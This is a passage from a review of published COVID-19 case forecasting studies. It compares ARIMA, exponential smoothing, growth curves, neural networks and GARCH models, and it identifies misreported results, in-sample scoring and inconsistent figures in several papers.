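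Two later papers also describe Tandon's study inaccurately. *Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia* repeats the claim that ARIMA(2,2,2) had the lowest value on all the measures, which the original table contradicts. *Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Time-Series Models for COVID-19 Forecasting in Saudi Arabia* credits the study with showing that ARIMA predicted COVID-19 cases better than support vector machines and wavelet neural networks, two machine-learning methods. Tandon and colleagues tested neither method. In their introduction, they cited earlier work for the claim that ARIMA was more capable than these methods at predicting "natural adversities".

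So three later papers cited results that the originals do not contain. Neither Singh's study nor Tandon's includes a comparison on held-out data, though the two may look like independent support for ARIMA in a literature review.

### Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the end of the pandemic

Yousaf and colleagues forecast far too few cases for Pakistan. In *Statistical analysis of forecasting COVID-19 for upcoming month in Pakistan* (2020), they fitted ARIMA models to official data, described the growth as highly exponential and predicted that confirmed cases would multiply by 2.7. Chandra, Jain and Chauhan compared this forecast with the outcome in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (2022). The 95% interval for the end of May ran from 5,681 to 33,079 cases, but Pakistan reported around 70,000, more than twice the upper limit.

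The lower end of the interval was also a problem. If the interval was symmetric, as it would be for a model of raw counts, the central forecast was 19,380. Dividing that by 2.7 gives a starting total of about 7,200, so the lower limit was some 1,500 cases below the starting total. A running total could fall that far only through a large correction to the records. By 24 April, WHO had recorded 11,155 cases in Pakistan, nearly twice the lower limit. Even if daily cases had stayed at that day's 642, the total would have passed the upper limit before the end of May.

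*Forecasting daily new infections, deaths and recovery cases due to COVID-19* reaches a similar conclusion about what appears to be the same forecast. It notes that the ARIMA forecast was further from the real data than another team's, which used a vector autoregression to model cases, deaths and recoveries together.

ARIMA forecasts could also be far too high. Alzahrani and colleagues used Saudi data up to 20 April 2020 to forecast 7,668 new cases a day by 21 May. As Chandra and colleagues point out, Saudi Arabia reported 2,532 on that date. The forecast assumed that the country would not adopt stringent control measures, so it was partly a warning, and judging it strictly would require knowing what would have happened without them. But anyone using it to plan for patients would have prepared for about three times as many new cases as were reported.

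Malki and colleagues tried to predict when the pandemic would end by applying a seasonal ARIMA model to several countries in *ARIMA models for predicting the end of COVID-19 pandemic*, published online in October 2020. The abstract says that infections in the countries with the most cases "will be manifested between Dec-2020 and Apr-2021". The wording is unclear, but given the title, it presumably means that infections would run their course by then. The abstract adds that a second rebound might follow within a year if governments eased precautions completely.

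Such an end date can hardly come from the ARIMA equation alone, because nothing in its usual long-run forecasts makes an epidemic end. Malki and colleagues say they derived the slowdown period from "the concept of normal distribution", which suggests that they assumed a bell-shaped wave whose second half mirrors its first. If so, the end date came from that assumption.

The window closed in the middle of India's second wave, which Chandra and colleagues date from February to June 2021. They report that India had the highest daily infections in the world around the wave's peak. The global total of cases had passed 238 million by 8 October 2021, compared with 11.5 million in WHO's report of 7 July 2020. The warning of a rebound was closer to what happened, but its accuracy is hard to judge because it applied only if precautions were completely eased, and no minimum size was given for what would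 count as a rebound.

### What a single forecast can establish

If we treat the interval for Pakistan as symmetric and normal, its standard deviation was about 7,000 cases, so the outcome was more than seven standard deviations above the central forecast. An error that large would practically never happen if the model's assumptions held, so this one miss is enough to reject the interval.

A correct forecast is much weaker evidence, because a wide enough interval will contain the outcome even if the model is poor, and most of the cumulative case count a day or two ahead is already known when the forecast is made. The ten correct forecasts in Singh's study were also not independent, since the countries shared the same virus and many imposed lockdowns at about the same time. The five wrong forecasts were all for countries in western Europe and were all too high, so one mistaken assumption about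 how those epidemics would decline could explain all five.

Chandra and colleagues collected several failed forecasts while arguing for a neural network, so their list is not a fair sample of ARIMA's record. The list also includes failures by other methods. Velásquez and Lara, for example, used Gaussian process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves, to forecast about 1.16 million infections in the United States at a peak around 14 July 2020. The reported total by then was more than 3.5 million. ARIMA was therefore not the only method to miss the epidemic's course. Judging whether it missed by more or less than a simpler method would require comparing their forecasts for the same days, none of which were used to fit either model.

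## Comparisons with simpler models on a single test period

A researcher can test whether ARIMA forecasts better than a simpler method by splitting a series at some date, fitting both models to the earlier part and comparing their forecasts with the later part. Several COVID-19 papers did this, but others with "forecasting" in the title compared only in-sample fit.

### ARIMA, exponential smoothing and random walks in 187 countries

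Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) ran the widest of these comparisons in *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases*, and they used more than one test period. They fitted each model to a country's first 45 days of data and forecast the next 28. They then repeated this, adding one day of data each time, until the data ended on 1 February 2021. For the ARIMA models, they chose $d$ with a stationarity test and $p$ and $q$ by AICc. The table gives the average MAPE over all days up to each horizon.

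| Method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.24% | 3.96% | 5.78% | 7.65% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.37% | 4.18% | 6.06% | 7.97% |
| Random walk with drift | 4.60% | 7.89% | 10.84% | 13.54% |
| Naive forecast | 5.69% | 9.80% | 13.38% | 16.58% |

ARIMA had the lowest average error at every horizon, but exponential smoothing's was only 4% to 6% higher. At one week, the gap was 0.13 percentage points, a tenth of the standard deviation of ARIMA's error across countries. Ahmad and colleagues call ARIMA's advantage marginal.

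The large lead over the random walks is less impressive than it looks, because neither random walk takes account of how many cases the country is reporting now. On a running total, the naive forecast predicts no new cases, and the random walk with drift predicts the average daily number since the country's first case, which includes the early weeks when there were few. A forecast that repeated the last week's daily average would have been just as simple and much harder to beat.

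The naive forecast's error helps to show how well ARIMA predicted new cases. If a total only rises, the naive forecast's percentage error is the share of the total that the country has reported since the forecast origin. Over the first week that share averaged 5.69% and ARIMA's error averaged 2.24%, so ARIMA missed the number of new cases by very roughly 40%, rising to 46% over four weeks. Dividing averages gives more weight to countries with fast growth. These are large errors for a health authority that wants to know how many new patients to expect.

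Ahmad and colleagues also report that all four methods systematically forecast too many cases, the random walks most of all. This can't be right for the naive forecast, which repeats the last total, because a running total hardly ever falls. Their formula subtracts the forecast from the actual value, so a positive average error means the forecasts were too low. They seem to have misread the sign, and if so, all four methods forecast too few cases.

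### ARIMA and earlyR in India

Kanagarathinam, Ponkumar and Kumar (2023), in *Performance Analysis of Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average (ARIMA) and 'earlyR' Statistical Models*, report that ARIMA outperformed earlyR by a far larger margin. The earlyR software package uses early case counts and the serial interval (the time between one case and the next in a chain of infection) to estimate how many people each case infects. A companion package then simulates future cases.

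They applied earlyR to data from the state of Tamil Nadu for 7 March to 16 April 2020, using an average serial interval of 4.7 days. They estimated that each case infected 1.16 others. The median projection for the next ten days was 806 cases, 35.1% below the 1,242 that the state reported. The reported count also exceeded the upper end of the projected range, 1,028.

For ARIMA they used a different series, India's national daily cases from 25 May to 16 June, and found a mean error of −1.9%. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in that mean. The average size of the daily error was about 5%, and the largest was 11.6%.

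ARIMA's score probably comes from held-out data, although Kanagarathinam and colleagues write that they used the data from 25 May to 16 June to develop the model. The forecasts rise in a straight line by 194 cases a day, as forecasts many days ahead from ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant would. The training errors also average 375 cases and 9.51%. The lowest count in the test period was 6,387, so an average error of 375 cases there would be at most 5.9%. The training data must therefore include earlier days with fewer cases.

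The gap between the methods remains when both are judged by their error in total cases. ARIMA's forecasts for its first ten days add up to 77,115 cases, against 75,747 reported, an error of 1.8%, while earlyR's total was off by 35.1%. But ARIMA forecast a large country where daily cases were climbing steadily, while earlyR forecast one state with about 100 cases a day near the start of its epidemic. Kanagarathinam and colleagues conclude that ARIMA is superior, although they never ran both methods on the same data.

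### Polynomials and growth curves

Argawu (2021), in *Modelling and Forecasting of COVID-19 New Cases*, fitted regressions, ARIMA and exponential smoothing to daily cases in ten African countries from 14 February to 6 September 2020. Argawu ranked the regressions of logged cases by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve explains. A cubic polynomial ranked first in six countries, a quadratic in three and a logarithmic curve in Algeria. The $R^2$ of these top-ranked curves ranged from 59% in Cameroon to 94% in South Africa. Argawu separately compared ARIMA with exponential smoothing by BIC, which penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does. Exponential smoothing ranked higher in seven countries and ARIMA in three.

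All of these scores are in-sample, and Argawu did not compare the regressions with the time-series models. The second comparison, between ARIMA and exponential smoothing, was partly a choice within the ARIMA family, because simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA model. The ARIMA model that won in Algeria and Egypt was a random walk. Smoothing won in seven countries, and in four of them, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria, the winning model was simple exponential smoothing. Argawu's forecasts for those four countries were therefore flat for the whole of the next month.

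Tekindal, Yonar and colleagues (2020) did much the same in *Analyzing COVID-19 outbreak for Turkey and Eight Country with Curve Estimation Models*, using cumulative cases up to 19 July 2020. The data covered eight countries in total: Turkey, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Russia, Canada and Japan. A cubic was the best polynomial for every country, with $R^2$ of at least 95%. They chose ARIMA for six countries and Brown's method, a version of Holt's with one smoothing parameter, for France and Canada. They held out no data, and all eight models had correlated residuals according to the Ljung-Box test.

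Their coefficients show how little a high $R^2$ can mean. Turkey's cubic, with an $R^2$ of 98.1%, is

$$C(t) = 18{,}163 - 2{,}193\,t + 45.591\,t^2 - 0.154\,t^3.$$

The paper describes the data as starting after each country's 100th case, but every regression has 180 observations, which is the number of days from 22 January to 19 July. If day 1 is 22 January, the curve gives Turkey about 16,000 cases on that date. It peaks at about 206,000 on day 169, before the data end, and then falls to about 142,000 by mid-August, which a running total cannot do. Its typical in-sample error works out at about 11,500 cases, against 241 for the ARIMA model. (That contest is lopsided, since ARIMA predicts each day's total from the previous day's, as in Tandon's Indian study.)

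Growth curves have the same weakness. *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* (Mangla, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) fitted four models to India's cumulative cases up to 20 December 2020, when the total was about 10 million. These were the models' forecasts, in millions.

| Model | 21 December | 4 January |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12.69 | 14.96 |
| Logistic | 5.07 | 5.09 |
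| Gompertz | 6.51 | 6.58 |
| ARIMA(1,2,5) | 10.13 | 10.40 |

The forecasts from the three curves were wrong by millions of cases on the first day. The logistic curve had an $R^2$ of 97.4%, but its forecast was about half the total already recorded, with a 95% interval of only 5.05 to 5.10 million. India had 10.77 million cases on 1 February in Ahmad's data, so only the ARIMA forecast was plausible.

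Mangla and colleagues ranked the models by in-sample error, but the ranking is meaningless as printed because ARIMA's RMSE of 0.20 is presumably in logarithms and the Gompertz curve's 1,351,553 is in cases. The forecasts are better evidence, but they do not show much skill in ARIMA, which was the most accurate because it started from the latest total. A straight line from that total at the current daily rate would also have beaten all three curves.

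Diaz Perez, Chinarro and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Growth Patterns of COVID-19 Cases*, also found that ARIMA fitted cumulative cases better than a Gompertz curve did, using data from Austria, Switzerland and Israel up to 19 May 2020. ARIMA's MAPE was 3.5% to 5.4% and the Gompertz curve's was 10% to 18%, again measured in-sample. They called both sets of forecasts excellent and predicted that Israel would have about 17,200 infections in total and that its pandemic would end by July. Israel had reported 652,246 infections by February 2021.

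Abolmaali and Shirzaei (2021) do describe a test period in *A comparative study of SIR Model, Linear Regression, Logistic Function and ARIMA*, which covers the United States, India, Brazil and Russia. ARIMA had the lowest mean squared error in all four countries, from 103 to 165, against 631 to 1,501 for the logistic curve and 2,602 to 3,561 for linear regression. SIR, a simple compartmental model, did worst. But they trained the logistic curve on 200 days and ARIMA on 180, so the test periods differed. The errors also cannot be in raw cases, because a mean squared error of 120 would mean a typical error of about 11 cases in a country with more than five million. Abolmaali and Shirzaei do not explain the scale, so the size of ARIMA's lead has no clear meaning.

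### A win and a loss against exponential smoothing

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran a clearer test in *Comparison of ARIMA, ES, GRNN and ARIMA–GRNN hybrid models*. They trained their models on daily cases from 1 March 2020 to 13 May 2021 and forecast the next 14 days. In India, the best ARIMA model had a MAPE of 10.2%, compared with 30.7% for exponential smoothing. In the United States, the best ARIMA model had a MAPE of 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for exponential smoothing.

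They tried three seasonal ARIMA models and one smoothing model in each country. They chose the best ARIMA model partly by its forecast performance, so ARIMA had three chances to do well on the test data. If they had chosen by AIC alone, ARIMA's scores would have been 10.9% in India and 20.0% in the United States. Its lead would have nearly disappeared in the United States but remained large in India.

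India's second wave had peaked on 6 May, a week before the training data ended, so the test favored models that had adjusted to the decline by then. The smoothing model's trend weight was 0.128. In the usual version of the method, each day's slope estimate puts 87.2% of its weight on the previous day's estimate, so after seven days of decline 38% of the weight would still be on the slope from before the peak. This may be why the method did so badly in India.

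*Forecasting COVID19 parameters using time-series* reports much lower errors for two simpler models than for ARIMA, but its ARIMA score comes from an earlier paper by other researchers. On Saudi data from 2 March to 31 May 2020, exponential smoothing had an RMSE of 18.4, Holt's method 20.9 and ARIMA 107.5. The newer study preprocessed the series and searched for the best parameters for Holt's method, and it gives both steps as reasons for the better scores. Without an ARIMA model fitted to the same preprocessed data, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the method.

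A third study shows that a result can depend on one misprint. *Comparison of Traditional and Hybrid Time Series Models for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases* (Prajapati, Swaraj and colleagues, 2021) compared ARIMA with Holt-Winters (Holt's method with a seasonal pattern) and Prophet (a forecasting tool from Facebook) on three held-out ten-day periods of India's cumulative cases in 2020.

| Test period | ARIMA: RMSE (MAPE) | Holt-Winters: RMSE (MAPE) | Prophet: RMSE (MAPE) |
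|---|---|---|---|
| 6–15 May | 502 (0.72%) | 3,557 (0.44%) | 4,485 (4.33%) |
| 21–30 July | 3,962 (0.25%) | 31,494 (1.66%) | 35,837 (1.95%) |
| 1–10 August | 3,499 (0.16%) | 10,152 (0.42%) | 87,261 (3.12%) |

Prajapati and colleagues conclude that ARIMA beat the other standard methods. For May, Holt-Winters has a higher RMSE than ARIMA but a lower MAPE. Its MAE of 279 is also impossible with an RMSE of 3,557, because over ten days the RMSE can be at most $\sqrt{10}$ times the MAE, or 883. Either the RMSE is ten times too high, in which case Holt-Winters beat ARIMA in May, or the MAE and MAPE are ten times too low.

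ARIMA clearly outperformed the smoothing model in July and August, but the smoothing model was at a disadvantage because its published formula multiplies the forecast by a seasonal factor. India's total in late July was about 1.4 million, so a 1% error in that factor would shift the forecast by 14,000 cases, more than three times ARIMA's RMSE. Multiplying makes sense for daily counts, where the weekday effect is a share of the day's cases, but it makes little sense for a running total.

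### ARIMA as a benchmark for neural networks

Later papers often used ARIMA as the baseline for neural networks to beat. In *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) compared ARIMA with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series step by step and carries information forward from earlier values. They also tested a hybrid in which the LSTM predicts ARIMA's residuals and adds the prediction to ARIMA's forecast. They used Malaysia's daily cases, recoveries and deaths from 4 January to 18 September 2021, and held out the data from 11 August onward for testing.

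| MAPE | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6.55% | 8.09% | 6.43% |
| Recoveries | 8.07% | 11.35% | 8.06% |
| Deaths | 14.39% | 42.06% | 15.28% |

Mahmud and colleagues write in their abstract that ARIMA performed poorly and that the LSTM improved accuracy. In their discussion, they write that ARIMA had the highest errors on every measure, but in their tables the LSTM ranks last on all three series. The discussion also gives the hybrid's MAPE as 10.58% for cases and 2.626% for deaths. Neither figure matches the tables, so the discussion may describe an earlier set of results.

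The hybrid's RMSE for cases was only 1.3% lower than ARIMA's. A Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in forecast errors could be due to chance, found no significant difference for cases or recoveries. For deaths, the test favoured the hybrid (p = 0.021), although ARIMA had the lower MAE and MAPE. That p-value matches a test on just seven forecasts, presumably those for the final week.

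The comparison was not fair to either method. The LSTM had a layer of 200 units, with more than 160,000 adjustable weights, and about 200 days of data to train them on. It also seems to have been tested on different days from ARIMA and the hybrid. Dividing the mean squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the actual counts, which is about 3.6 million for ARIMA and the hybrid and 4.2 million for the LSTM. The LSTM may have used the first days of the test period as input.

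Mahmud and colleagues chose an odd ARIMA specification for cases, ARIMA(7,4,6), which differences the series four times. Its long-run forecasts follow a cubic curve. Differencing four times also multiplies the variance of any independent daily noise by 70, which the moving-average terms then have to correct for. They justify the choice by the model's RMSE of 1,602.76, which is also its final test score, so they apparently chose the order using the test data. They included neither a naive forecast nor exponential smoothing, and they acknowledge that using a single split may have biased the results.

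Neural networks did little better in other comparisons. In Wang's study, a generalised regression neural network, which predicts from similar stretches of past data, had errors of 52% in India and 67% in the United States. *A hybrid of artificial neural network, exponential smoothing, and ARIMA models* (2021) found that exponential smoothing and ARIMA each had lower mean absolute errors than a neural network or a hybrid on worldwide daily cases. In Prajapati's July test, an LSTM was off by 8.5% of the cumulative total, compared with 0.25% for ARIMA.

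Hybrid models did not always beat ARIMA. Wang's hybrid of ARIMA and a neural network did better than ARIMA in the United States, at 17.3%, and worse in India, at 11.7%. Prajapati's hybrid beat ARIMA in every reported test. The 35.3% improvement in the abstract is for the United States, but in the three Indian tests of cumulative cases, the RMSE fell by 13% to 21%.

### Why the results conflict

Which model performs best depends heavily on the test period. *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models* fitted three models to the same US daily cases. A growth curve forecast falling cases and a long-run total of 13.1 million, a compartmental model forecast rising cases and a total of 106.1 million, and ARIMA forecast steady cases and a total of 10.0 million. A test in a week of falling cases would have favoured the growth curve, and one in a steady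 week would have favoured ARIMA. All three long-run projections were poor. The US total had reached 26.3 million by 1 February 2021, more than the growth curve and ARIMA had projected.

Extrapolation looks easy when cases change smoothly over the test period. In Kanagarathinam's test, India's cases rose in nearly a straight line, as their ARIMA model had forecast. *Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Time-Series Models for COVID-19 Forecasting in Saudi Arabia* tested seven models on two successive 28-day periods in early 2021. ARIMA was best in both, and three versions of exponential smoothing tied for second in the first period. In the second period, ARIMA's MAPE was 0.01% and its MAE was 41.8 cases. An error of that size is 0.01% only of a number in the hundreds of thousands, so the model must have been forecasting the running total.

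The error also depends on whether the model forecasts cumulative or daily cases. For the same ten days in May, ARIMA's error in Prajapati's study was 0.72% for India's cumulative cases and 7.80% for its daily cases. Comparing errors across papers is therefore risky even when the units are clear, and sometimes they are not. Wang and colleagues write that their errors are smaller than the 4.752 to 5.849 that another team found for Italy, Spain and France, but their own 0.102 is a fraction (10.2%), while the European figures are almost certainly percentages.

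Unequal tuning can favour either side. Suppose four models are equally good and their errors on a test period are independent. If three are ARIMA models and the fourth is not, an ARIMA model will come first three times out of four. The real advantage is smaller because similar ARIMA models make similar errors, but it still comes from trying more of them. An automatic search can also tune one side more than the other. *Forecasting COVID-19 confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries* searched for the best ARIMA orders, and one of the models it compared with the result was a smoothing spline that is a special case of ARIMA(0,2,2).

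Forecast errors within a 14-day test period are not independent. If a model gets the growth rate wrong at the forecast origin, most of its later errors will have the same sign. Results can also vary widely between countries. In Prajapati's test of 6–15 May, ARIMA was off by 0.34% of cumulative cases in the United States and 5.2% in Brazil. Testing from many forecast dates reduces the role of luck.

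### The pattern that survives

Over one or two weeks, models that start from the latest counts do better than curves fitted to the whole epidemic. This explains why ARIMA outperformed the growth curves in India and why the cubic model failed in Turkey. *Prediction of global omicron pandemic using ARIMA, MLR, and Prophet models* also found that ARIMA had lower held-out errors than multiple linear regression or Prophet on global daily cases in early 2022.

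Exponential smoothing also starts from recent counts, and ARIMA's advantage over it is much smaller and less certain. The difference of about 5% in Ahmad's study is the best estimate here because the study covers many countries and forecast dates. Wang's American result is similar. The much larger gaps elsewhere coincide with a recent peak, a borrowed score or a poorly chosen seasonal pattern. A few hundred daily counts seem to be too little data for neural networks on their own to beat either method.

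Argawu, Tekindal and Mangla all fitted their regression curves to the whole epidemic. Their comparisons leave out an obvious alternative, a straight line through the last two weeks of logged counts. It would be just as simple, would start close to the current level and would follow the current growth rate. ARIMA beat the longer curves, but we can't tell from that whether it would beat this line.

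## GARCH models fitted to COVID-19 data

A few researchers added GARCH to their models of COVID-19 cases or deaths. Most of them tested the accuracy of only the central forecast, although GARCH describes the size of the errors around it. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether GARCH improves prediction intervals, where it should help most.

### Ekinci's test in nine countries

*Modelling and Forecasting of Growth Rate of New COVID-19 Cases* (Ekinci, 2021) compared ARMA models with and without GARCH for the United States, India, Brazil, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Germany. Turkey also had enough cases to qualify, but Ekinci excluded it because its series had two structural breaks, so the sample omits a country where forecasting would have been especially hard.

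Ekinci modelled the growth rate of the seven-day average of daily cases, starting when a country first passed 100 new cases a day. The models were ARMA models, which are ARIMA models with $d=0$. They suit a growth rate because a growth rate is already a difference. An automatic procedure chose the lags by AIC, with a maximum of four. Ekinci then added a GARCH(1,1) variance equation to each model. Two further versions, threshold GARCH (TGARCH) and exponential GARCH (EGARCH), let an unexpected rise affect the variance differently from an equally large unexpected fall.

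Ekinci estimated the models on data from March 2020 to March 2021 and tested them mainly on one-day-ahead forecasts for each day of April 2021. Ekinci also scored one-day-ahead forecasts during each country's waves, counting the 15 days on either side of a peak as a wave. By this definition India had one wave and Russia two, so the later rows of the table cover fewer countries.

| Test period | Countries tested | Countries where ARMA-GARCH had a lower RMSE than ARMA |
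|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 9 | 9 |
| First wave | 9 | 9 |
| Second wave | 8 | 6 |
| Third wave | 7 | 3 |

In the second wave, GARCH performed better in six of the eight countries. The paper's results section lists the exceptions as France and the United Kingdom, but its conclusion lists France and Russia. In the third wave, around March 2021, GARCH performed better in the United States, Brazil and Germany, slightly worse in France, the United Kingdom and Italy, and much worse in Spain. The ranking therefore changed in at least Italy and Spain between two test periods that were close together.

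The asymmetric versions did not consistently reduce errors. In April, TGARCH had lower errors than plain GARCH in every country except Russia and Spain, but mostly by small margins. In the first wave, both asymmetric versions did worse than plain GARCH in Italy, Spain and Germany, and sometimes worse than ARMA. In the third wave, they raised the error in most countries.

Only the April forecasts are clearly held out. The first two waves fall inside the estimation period, and Ekinci does not mention re-estimating the models on earlier data, so those scores are probably in-sample. This limits what we can conclude from the nine wins in the first wave, because an ARMA model with constant variance has close to the smallest squared error its equation allows over the whole estimation period. If GARCH with the same lags does better around the peaks, it must do about as much worse on other days.

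### Why GARCH may have helped in April

GARCH outperformed in all nine April comparisons, which is still evidence that it improved the central forecast. It can do so because estimating the two equations jointly gives volatile days less weight in the mean equation. Ekinci's data contained some extremely volatile days. In France, the daily growth rate ranged from −78.25% to 107.94%. These are changes in logarithms, so the seven-day average fell by more than half on one day and almost tripled on another.

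For a seven-day average to triple overnight, the new day's count must exceed the count it replaces by about 14 times the previous average. No epidemic grows that fast, and a batch of late records or a correction is a far more likely cause. Ekinci reports a standard deviation of 11.35 percentage points for France, which implies that those two days account for about a third of the squared variation in a year of French growth rates. Such days pull an ordinary ARMA estimate towards them, while GARCH gives them less weight.

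Much of GARCH's advantage may therefore have come from bad records. Ekinci adjusted two outliers in the American data and one in the German data, but mentions no adjustment for France. It would have been useful to also compare GARCH with a constant-variance ARMA model, fitted after removing the outliers or with a method that limits their influence. If that model had performed as well as GARCH, the gain would not have come from predictable changes in volatility.

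### What a one-day forecast of a seven-day average tests

Let $A_t$ be the average of the seven daily counts up to day $t$. When a new count enters the average, the oldest one leaves, so

$$A_t - A_{t-1} = \frac{N_t - N_{t-7}}{7}.$$

A forecaster predicting the seven-day average one day ahead already knows six of its seven counts and the count that will drop out of the average. Only $N_t$ is unknown, and the average divides any error in predicting it by seven.

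In Ekinci's April results for the United States, the largest error in the forecast seven-day average was 3,522 cases for ARMA and 1,504 for ARMA-GARCH. These errors are equivalent to misjudging a single day's count by about 24,700 and 10,500 cases. ARMA-GARCH did better, but both models look more accurate on the average than they would on the daily count.

The formula also suggests a simple competitor. Suppose daily counts vary independently around a constant level, with variance $\sigma^2$ and no weekday pattern. A forecast that the average will stay the same has an error variance of $2\sigma^2/49$, because both the new count and the departing one contain noise. A forecaster who looks up the departing count, and expects the new one to equal the current average, reduces this to

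$$\frac{1}{49}\left(1+\frac{1}{7}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The RMSE falls by 24% without a variance equation. If the counts had a weekday pattern, the forecaster would adjust the expected count for the day of the week. Ekinci's models used at most four lags of the smoothed growth rate, so they could not directly use the count leaving the smoothing window. Ekinci did not compare them with a naive forecast.

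Averaging also affects the apparent volatility. If a laboratory reports a large backlog on one day, the seven-day average jumps when that count enters and drops when it leaves a week later. One reporting error produces two large shocks of opposite sign, with several ordinary days between them. GARCH(1,1) raises the variance the day after the first shock, when nothing unusual is expected, and lets it decline before the second, even though the forecaster already knows its date.

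Ekinci did not score prediction intervals and suggested that future research forecast three or seven days ahead. Forecasting seven days ahead would be a much harder test, because the average being forecast would include no known counts.

### Ten days in the United Arab Emirates

Kamalov and Thabtah (2021) used a longer horizon in *Forecasting Covid-19*, forecasting daily cases in the United Arab Emirates ten days ahead. They had data from 1 April to 1 December 2020 and tested their models on 6–15 November. To remove the trend, they fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the daily counts and modelled the differences from that curve.

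One model was a seasonal ARMA with one autoregressive term and a moving-average term at lag 7. The stated reason for using a seasonal model was that flu is seasonal, but a seven-day term describes the weekly reporting cycle. The other model was an autoregression with eight lags and an ARCH(1) variance equation.

| Mean absolute error over ten days | Seasonal ARMA | AR-ARCH | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
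| Detrended series | 67.96 | 63.1 | 82.62 |
| Daily cases | 63.1 | 64.84 | not given |

The country averaged 1,174.6 new cases a day in the test period, so both models' errors were about 5.5% of the average. Kamalov and Thabtah call the models equally effective. The model with ARCH did not forecast daily cases any better, but the comparison could not isolate the effect of ARCH because the two models also have different mean equations. Isolating it would have required a comparison with the same eight-lag autoregression without ARCH.

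The two rows of the table should be identical, because subtracting the same curve from both the forecast and the outcome leaves the error unchanged. But the models rank in opposite orders in the two rows. The seasonal model's training error also differs, at 66.83 on the detrended series and 116.7 on daily cases.

A likely explanation is the paper's formula for converting the forecasts back to cases. It subtracts the detrended forecast from the previous day's actual count, when it should add that forecast to the polynomial. If Kamalov and Thabtah calculated their results this way, they used each day's actual count to predict the next day's and did not forecast cases ten days ahead.

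A more serious problem is that the polynomial seems to have been fitted to data that included the ten test days and the two weeks after them. Kamalov and Thabtah describe fitting it to the whole series and mention no separate fit to the training days. In a real forecast, they would have had to extend a fourth-degree polynomial beyond the data, where such curves can rise or fall steeply.

This matters because forecasts of the detrended series soon return to its mean, which is near zero. If properly converted to cases, the forecasts for later days would nearly equal the polynomial. The 5.5% error may therefore partly measure how well the polynomial fits days that were used to estimate it. Even the naive forecast had this advantage, since it was also for the detrended series.

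The paper reports that the outcomes lay well within the AR-ARCH model's confidence bounds. Ten outcomes are too few to establish that 95% intervals have the right coverage, and intervals that were much too wide would also have contained all ten. The paper also gives no intervals from a constant-variance model for comparison.

### A TGARCH model of deaths in Iraq

*Time series analysis of the number of Covid-19 deaths in Iraq* (Shukur and Kadhim, 2021) models deaths rather than cases because many infected people stayed at home and were not counted as cases. Shukur and Kadhim differenced 352 daily counts, from 4 March 2020 to 18 February 2021, once and compared three variance models by AIC, where lower is better. The AIC was 6.930 for ARCH(1), 6.513 for GARCH(1,1) and 6.499 for TGARCH(1,1). The software evidently divided these values by the number of observations. Without that division, the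 AIC for GARCH is about 146 points lower than for ARCH, and the AIC for TGARCH is about five points lower than for GARCH.

The direction of the estimated asymmetry is unusual. On the usual reading of the coefficients, an unexpected rise in deaths adds 0.232 times its square to the next day's variance, while an unexpected fall subtracts 0.086 times its square. Counts tend to vary more when they are high, so a model of raw counts could produce this pattern simply because rises lead to higher counts and falls to lower ones. The negative coefficient can also make the next day's variance negative, which is impossible. If the standard deviation is seven deaths, this happens after an unexpected fall of more than 23.

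Shukur and Kadhim also accept that the residuals are normally distributed, based on a Jarque-Bera statistic of 38.39 and a p-value of 0.063. This test compares the skewness and tails of the residuals with those of a normal distribution. But a statistic of 38.39 corresponds to a p-value of about five in a billion, not 0.063, so the test firmly rejects normality.

After choosing TGARCH, they made their forecasts with exponential smoothing. The best of four smoothing methods, an additive Holt-Winters model, had an RMSE of 7.28 deaths. Dividing the reported sum of squared errors by the squared RMSE gives 352, the total number of observations, so the RMSE is in-sample.

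The published forecasts for the next two weeks look implausibly accurate. Nine of the 14 match the reported deaths exactly, and none misses by more than two. Their RMSE is 0.9 deaths, about an eighth of the in-sample error. Iraq averaged 20.5 deaths a day in those two weeks. If deaths occurred independently, even forecasts equal to the true expected number each day would have an RMSE of about 4.5. The match, whatever its cause, is not evidence for TGARCH, because TGARCH does not appear in the smoothing equations.

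### Testing ARIMA residuals for ARCH effects

A researcher can also fit an ARIMA model first and then test whether to add an ARCH equation for its errors. The usual test, Engle's Lagrange multiplier (LM) test, regresses each squared residual on the squared residuals of the previous few days. If large errors tend to follow large errors, the regression explains some of the variation. The test statistic is the number of observations times the regression's $R^2$.

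In *Forecasting COVID-19 Cases Using Alpha-Sutte Indicator*, Attanayake and Perera (2020) applied this test to cumulative cases in eight countries up to September 2020. For each country, they tested the three ARIMA models with the lowest information criteria. They found unequal variance for Italy, New Zealand, the United States, Brazil, Pakistan, Spain and South Africa. India's models passed the test but had correlated residuals. They suggested combining ARIMA with ARCH for the other seven countries but did not fit such a model.

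The evidence for ARCH effects in the American data conflicts. For ARIMA(3,2,3), the LM test indicated unequal variance, but a Ljung-Box test on the squared residuals showed no significant correlation. Both tests measure whether the sizes of nearby errors are related, so ARCH effects should usually show up in both.

A significant LM test on raw counts is also weak evidence for GARCH. Errors in raw counts grow and shrink with each wave, so large squared errors cluster and the test will probably reject constant variance. Attanayake and Perera differenced the raw totals twice, which does not remove this pattern.

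They instead recommended the Alpha-Sutte indicator, a formula that predicts the next value from the previous four. Its errors on the final 10% of the data ranged from 0.03% to 1.28% of cumulative cases. They concluded that it outperformed ARIMA, but gave no ARIMA forecast errors for the same days. They had rejected ARIMA because of its residuals, which do not necessarily make its central forecasts poor.

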